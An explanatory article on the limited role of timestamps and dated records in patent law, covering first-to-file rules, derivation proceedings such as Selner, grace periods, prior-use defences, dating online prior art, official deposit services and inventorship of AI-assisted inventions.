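An early date can help support a claim to a work in a copyright case, but it does much less for someone who wants a patent. Nearly every country gives the patent to the first inventor who files an application, even if another inventor had the idea earlier, so a private timestamp gives its owner no right to a patent.

Suppose Mira invents a bicycle lock. On 10 January 2026 she writes a full description, anchors its digest in Bitcoin and tells nobody. Omar independently invents the same lock and files a patent application on 9 March. Mira files hers on 15 June. If the lock meets the other requirements, Omar gets the patent, even if he accepts that Mira's timestamp is genuine. His application also blocks hers, because once a patent office publishes an application, normally after keeping it secret for 18 months, it counts against anyone who filed later.

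The result depends on what Mira did in January:

| What Mira did on 10 January | Who can get a European patent | Who can get a US patent |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored a digest and kept the description secret | Omar | Omar |
| Published the description | Nobody | Mira |
| Filed a patent application | Mira | Mira |

She could have secured her January date by filing a US *provisional application*, which needs a full description but no formal claims. It costs a few hundred dollars at most and would have given her a year to file complete applications in the US and most other countries.

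The belief that a dated notebook protects an invention comes partly from older US law. Until March 2013, the US gave the patent to the first person to invent, so inventors had witnesses sign and date their notebook pages. An applicant could overcome another person's recent publication by proving that she had made the invention before the publication appeared. Applicants can still do this only if the old law governs their application.

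### Derivation and the Valentine's Day e-mails

The first person to file can still lose if he took the invention from somebody else. In the US, a later applicant can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), to find that the first filer *derived* the invention from her. Such cases are rare. The law firm Finnegan once counted 23 petitions since the procedure began in 2013, and only one had reached a final decision.

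A later case, *Global Health Solutions v. Selner*, depended on the times of a few e-mails. Marc Selner and Bradley Burnam had worked together on a wound ointment that suspends tiny droplets of disinfectant solution in petroleum jelly without an emulsifier, the ingredient that normally keeps oil and water from separating. The method was to heat the jelly to 40–45°C and the solution to 50°C before mixing them. Selner applied for a patent on 4 August 2017, and Burnam's company applied four days later. The company said Burnam had thought of the method and e-mailed it to Selner.

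The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Marc Selner* (2023) found that Burnam had not sent Selner the complete method until 4:04 p.m. on 14 February 2014. Selner therefore had to show that he already had the method when Burnam sent it.

| Selner's evidence | What the Board made of it |
|---|---|
| E-mails of 21 and 22 January about melting the jelly | They didn't give the two temperatures |
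| An early version of the ointment | It began to separate overnight, or even within hours |
| A January batch that he said stayed stable for weeks | Nobody else confirmed what was in it or that it was stable |
| Mixing instructions e-mailed at 12:22 p.m. on 14 February, and the temperatures at 12:55 p.m. | Together they contained the whole method |

The January e-mails were older than Burnam's message, but they covered only part of the invention. A timestamp on an incomplete description would have failed for the same reason.

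US patent law also requires *corroboration*, meaning evidence that doesn't come only from the inventor. A law clerk working for Selner's lawyer had logged into Selner's AOL account and printed the February messages. The Board accepted this evidence, noting that the clerk had found the messages in an account with a well-known e-mail provider and not on Selner's own computer. It found further support in the wording of Burnam's message, which closely followed Selner's instructions, and in a later e-mail from Burnam to Selner's daughter about "this magic goo he invented".

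In August 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, upheld the result but corrected the Board's reasoning. The Board had asked which man conceived the invention first. According to White & Case's *The Federal Circuit clarifies AIA derivation standards*, the court held that the later applicant must show that he conceived the invention and communicated it to the first filer before the first filer applied. The first filer can answer by proving that he conceived it independently before receiving that communication, even if he wasn't the first to conceive it.

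Suppose Burnam had worked out the method on 1 February and Selner had worked it out independently on 10 February. Selner would still have won, because Burnam's e-mail didn't arrive until the 14th. The Board's mistake made no difference, since Selner couldn't have taken the method from a message that arrived after he had written it down. Crouch (2025) concludes in *Love Letters Gone Wrong* that derivation remains a narrow exception to the first-to-file rule.

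Crouch puts the gap between the e-mails at three hours. The Board's decision gives Burnam's time as Eastern but quotes Selner's without a time zone. If Selner's messages showed Pacific time, the gap was only nine minutes, though he would still have been first. An RFC 3161 token avoids this ambiguity because it records the time in UTC.

A token from 12:55 p.m. would also have strengthened Selner's corroboration, since its date wouldn't have depended on him or his lawyer's clerk. It wouldn't have shown that the method was Selner's own, because Burnam could have described it to him by telephone that morning. A token would have helped Burnam less, because he had to prove that he told Selner about the invention, and sending a digest to a time-stamping authority doesn't reveal the invention to anyone.

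### Grace periods

The US lets an inventor publish her invention and still apply for a patent within a year. If an examiner cites a publication from that year against her, she can file one of two declarations under Rule 130:

- A *declaration of attribution* states that the publication came from her, or from someone who got the invention from her. Drafts and e-mails can support it.
- A *declaration of prior public disclosure* states that she had already made the same thing public before another person published it. She must give the date and supply a copy of anything she published in print or online.

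Suppose Mira posted her description online on 10 January, Omar posted his own on 1 February, and she filed in June. Her declaration would stop Omar's post from counting against her application, but only for what she had already disclosed. If he had added an alarm to the lock, his disclosure of the alarm would still count against it.

A timestamp on a description she kept secret wouldn't support the second declaration, because the exception requires a public disclosure. The Federal Circuit applied that requirement strictly in *Sanho v. Kaijet* in 2024. The inventor had privately sold thousands of devices before a rival filed the application that was later used against him. A sale reveals much more than a digest does, but the court held that a private sale doesn't publicly disclose an invention.

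European patent law has no general grace period. It forgives a disclosure only if it happened in the six months before filing and either somebody abused the inventor's trust or she showed the invention at one of a few official exhibitions. Mira would therefore lose her chance of a European patent if she published her description to prove its date. Anchoring a digest lets her keep a record without that risk while she prepares her application.

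### Continuing to use an invention

A dated record can also help someone who doesn't want a patent but wants to keep using an invention that another person has patented. Most countries have a *prior-use* defence for this, but the requirements vary.

In the US, the user must have put the invention to commercial use there, in good faith, at least a year before the patent owner filed or first disclosed it publicly. She must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. Suppose Mira's lock depends on a secret way of hardening steel, which she has used in her factory since January. She would have no US defence against a patent that Omar applied for in March, since two months is too short. In Germany or the UK, using the process before March, or making serious preparations to use it, could be enough.

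Timestamps on production records would make it hard for Omar to argue that she had faked them for the lawsuit. But a timestamped description of the process wouldn't show that she had used it. To prove use, she would need evidence such as machine settings, orders for materials, and testimony from her staff.

French law is more generous, because someone who *possessed* the invention in good faith on French territory before the patent's filing date can use it there, even if she hadn't started production. If Mira lived in France, her anchored description could be her main evidence, but she would still have to connect it to herself and show that it described the complete invention. The defence would let her make the locks in France, but it wouldn't let her sell licences to other companies or stop Omar from making the locks.

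### When a document becomes public

A person accused of infringing a patent can also try to have it cancelled by using prior art to show that the invention wasn't new. IPKat's *Non-reproducible commercial products are prior art (G1/23)* (2025) quotes the European definition of prior art, which covers everything "made available to the public" in writing, by speech, by use or in any other way before the filing date. The European Patent Office (EPO), in *General remarks and definition*, stresses how broad this is, since a disclosure counts regardless of its place, language or age.

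A secret document isn't prior art, and publishing its digest doesn't change that. If Mira releases the description in September, it becomes prior art only then, even though she anchored it in January.

In July 2025 the EPO's highest board decided in G 1/23 that a product on the market can be prior art even if a skilled person couldn't reproduce it. Such a product differs from an unpublished document timestamped on a blockchain because buyers can at least examine it.

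Examiners also now search for a wider range of disclosures. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets an inventor start seeking patents in many countries with a single application. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers the treaty, its rules now define relevant prior art as everything made public anywhere "by any means". GJE's *UKIPO update* dates this change to 1 January 2026 and says it adds unwritten disclosures. A talk or an online video can now count directly, so proof of when it took place or went online matters more.

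### Dating web pages at the European Patent Office

Much prior art is now online, and the EPO's *Internet disclosures* explains how to date it. The examiner first decides whether a date is correct, then whether the content was public on that date. A timestamp helps only with the first question. If a researcher saves a report on a private server in May and opens the server to everyone in July, a timestamp from May is accurate, but the report was public only from July. A page behind a password or a paywall can still be public if its readers have no duty to keep it confidential.

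The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. The EPO's boards of appeal once required proof beyond reasonable doubt for web pages, but *Publication date*, the EPO's digest of its case law, records that later decisions rejected that standard. An examiner normally accepts a date printed on the page, and the applicant has to prove it wrong. The EPO argues that a page an examiner happened to find is very unlikely to have been manipulated. That reasoning is weaker when a competitor supplies the page to attack a patent. Under the guidelines, the EPO then considers the competitor's interests and when the competitor submitted the page.

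If a page has no date, or the applicant shows that its date is unreliable, the examiner can look for a date in other sources. The EPO's *Disclosures which have no date or an unreliable date* suggests several, all of which have limits.

| Source of the date | Limit |
|---|---|
| A copy in a web archive, such as the Wayback Machine | The archive may have saved a page but not the files it links to |
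| The edit history of a wiki page or a software project | Some systems accept whatever date the editor's computer supplies |
| Dates that a computer adds to files, forum messages or blog posts | They may show when somebody saved a file, not when it became public |
| The date a search engine indexed the page | It is later than the actual publication |
| A date hidden in the page's code | The examiner must be able to tell the applicant how they obtained it |
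| Copies on other websites | The copies may need dating too |

If none of these gives a date before the application, the examiner can't use the page against it. The EPO's *Technical details and general remarks* points out that the time zone can also determine whether a page can be used if it appeared close to the filing date.

Neither digests nor blockchains are on the list, and the closest item is the edit histories of software projects. Git, the most common system for recording changes to software, identifies each version by a digest that depends on the version before it, much as Haber and Stornetta's timestamps did. This exposes changes to old versions, but the dates come from the programmer's own computer, so she can set them to any date. An outside record of when she uploaded the code is better evidence.

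Examiners weigh each piece of evidence on its merits, so nothing prevents them from considering a TSA's token or a Bitcoin anchor. Nobody seems to have reported an EPO decision that turned on one. The boards have relied on more familiar records and on witnesses:

- In T 0454/18, an opponent needed to show that a PDF had been online in 2006. The Wayback Machine had saved a page linking to it. Just Patent Law's *T 0454/18* (2022) reports that the author swore he had put the file online in December 2005 and never changed it, and the board believed him. A timestamp from 2005 could have confirmed that the file was unchanged, but the opponent would still have needed the archived link to show that it was public.
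- In a case that NLO describes, the board was satisfied that somebody had uploaded a document to the public server of 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile phones, well before the filing date of March 2008. The upload was enough to make it prior art.
- In T 0013/20, according to Marks & Clerk's *Google Wayback Machine library stamp proving publication*, discrepancies in the evidence about an alleged earlier publication helped the patent's owner.

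### Dating web pages in the United States

The USPTO's examination manual leads to similar results. An online document counts as prior art from the day it was posted publicly. An examiner who can't find a sufficiently early publication or retrieval date can't use the document as prior art, though it may still help show the general state of knowledge. Under the manual, the date on a Wayback Machine copy is sufficient unless the applicant offers evidence against it.

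Under US law, interested people must also have been able to find the document with reasonable effort. In *SRI International v. Internet Security Systems* (2008), a researcher had left a paper on an open file server for seven days so that a reviewer could read it. The Federal Circuit held that a trial was needed to decide whether the paper was public, partly because the server had no index to lead other people to it.

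This requirement creates a problem for anyone who publishes an invention only to stop others from patenting it. If she put the whole text in a blockchain transaction instead of its digest, the date would be reliable and anyone could read the text, but a court might decide that no engineer would have thought to look there. It is safer to publish on an ordinary website that search engines index and save a copy in a web archive. She could also record the page's digest on a blockchain to show later that nobody had changed the text.

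### Deposits with an official office

Some intellectual property offices run their own services for dating records. A deposit receives an official date, but it isn't a patent application.

The Benelux office, which serves Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, offers the *i-DEPOT* as evidence that an idea or design existed on the date of deposit. It says the deposit gives no exclusive right. France's patent office, INPI, offers the *e-Soleau*, the online version of a sealed envelope that French inventors have used for about a century. INPI says the e-Soleau establishes a creation's date with certainty and identifies the author. Unlike a TSA's token, the e-Soleau records who made the deposit, but INPI doesn't check whether that person created the work. The e-Soleau is especially useful in France because an inventor there can rely on mere possession of an invention to keep using it.

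Both offices store the deposited file for a limited period, which the owner can extend. An inventor whose laptop fails can recover the exact file, but she must renew the deposit before it expires and trust the office to keep the file secret.

WIPO opened a third service, WIPO PROOF, in May 2020. It worked like an ordinary TSA, so WIPO received only the digest of each file. Colin and Jacobson (2020) compared it to posting a certified letter to oneself and leaving it sealed. They noted that it did not replace any system for registering rights, and suggested that countries belonging to WIPO's treaties might recognise the tokens as proof that a file existed. However, the treaties on patent applications and trademarks don't oblige a court to do so.

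WIPO stopped issuing tokens on 31 January 2022, less than two years after the launch. In its announcement, WIPO cited rapid changes in the market and a new look at the business case. Managing IP's *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand* gives a blunter reason in its headline, and reports that WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, said the organisation shouldn't compete with private companies.

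The closure didn't invalidate the tokens. WIPO describes them as "indefinitely valid", which is too strong, since they need renewing like any other TSA's. WIPO also explains how to check a token with OpenSSL, a free program, using the original file, the token and two certificate files from WIPO's website.

WIPO also promised to keep its storage and verification services open to existing customers for five years. *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's patent office (IPOS), gives the last day as 31 January 2027. Customers whose only copy of a token is in their WIPO account should download it before then and save the two certificate files with it.

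### Inventions made with AI

AI makes it harder to decide who, if anyone, invented something. In November 2025, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* replaced its February 2024 guidance. The earlier guidance borrowed a test for joint inventors, which asks whether each person contributed significantly to the invention. The USPTO now says this test does not apply when one person works with an AI system, because only people can be inventors and so there is no second inventor to consider. The test still applies when several people work together, whether or not they use AI.

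When only one person is involved, she must have *conceived* the invention, which means she had "a specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem. A goal or a research plan isn't enough. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and accepts that they may generate ideas. In *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) treated the guidance as current in March 2026 and called it a significant policy shift.

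The guidance also warns that an inventor who can't describe her invention in detail can't later prove that she had it fully in mind. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore advises companies to document what people contributed. Dated records are useful if they show the solution and not only the problem.

Suppose a chemist wants a paint that resists salt water. At 10:00 she timestamps a note giving the ingredients and their proportions. An AI company's records show that she first asked its chatbot about paint at 14:00 that day. The two times show that she didn't get the formula from that conversation, though she might have got it from another chatbot or a colleague.

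Now suppose she wrote only "find a zinc compound that resists salt" in her note, and the chatbot supplied the formula. The note is equally well dated, but it records only a goal. She might argue that she conceived the invention when she recognised which of the chatbot's suggestions would work, but the guidance doesn't settle whether that is enough. If she tested the formula, found that it cracked and worked out a different mixture herself, records of that work would make her case much stronger. But a complete chat log could hurt her case by showing that the decisive idea came from the chatbot.

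Examiners will rarely ask for such records, because the USPTO presumes that an application names the right inventors. A dispute over inventorship is more likely to arise years later, when the patent's owner sues a competitor and the competitor tries to invalidate the patent. The chemist should therefore keep her records for as long as the patent lasts.

An applicant who names the wrong inventor can also lose her filing date. Someone who applies abroad can normally use that filing date for a US application filed within a year, but the USPTO won't accept this if the foreign application names an AI system as the only inventor. A rival who filed between the two applications would then come first.

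The EPO also requires a human inventor. A new edition of its guidelines took effect in April 2026. Under a section on AI, parties remain responsible for complying with patent law when they use AI tools, according to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*.

#### Machine-written prior art

An AI system can also produce text that blocks other people's patents. Someone could use a model to write descriptions of ten million chemical mixtures, then publish them online. If a company later tried to patent one of those mixtures, an examiner might cite the published description.

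The USPTO asked the public in April 2024 whether it should treat AI-generated disclosures differently from human ones, but its 2025 guidance deals only with inventorship. The ordinary definitions of prior art are based on whether something was public and don't mention who or what wrote it. Machine-written text therefore appears to count if it meets the usual requirements.

One of these is that a description must give a skilled person enough information to make the invention. A bare list of ten million mixtures may fail this test, but US examiners presume that a publication passes it, so the applicant would have to show why the description isn't enough. She could also argue that nobody could have found one mixture among ten million. The examiner would need the date the collection went online.
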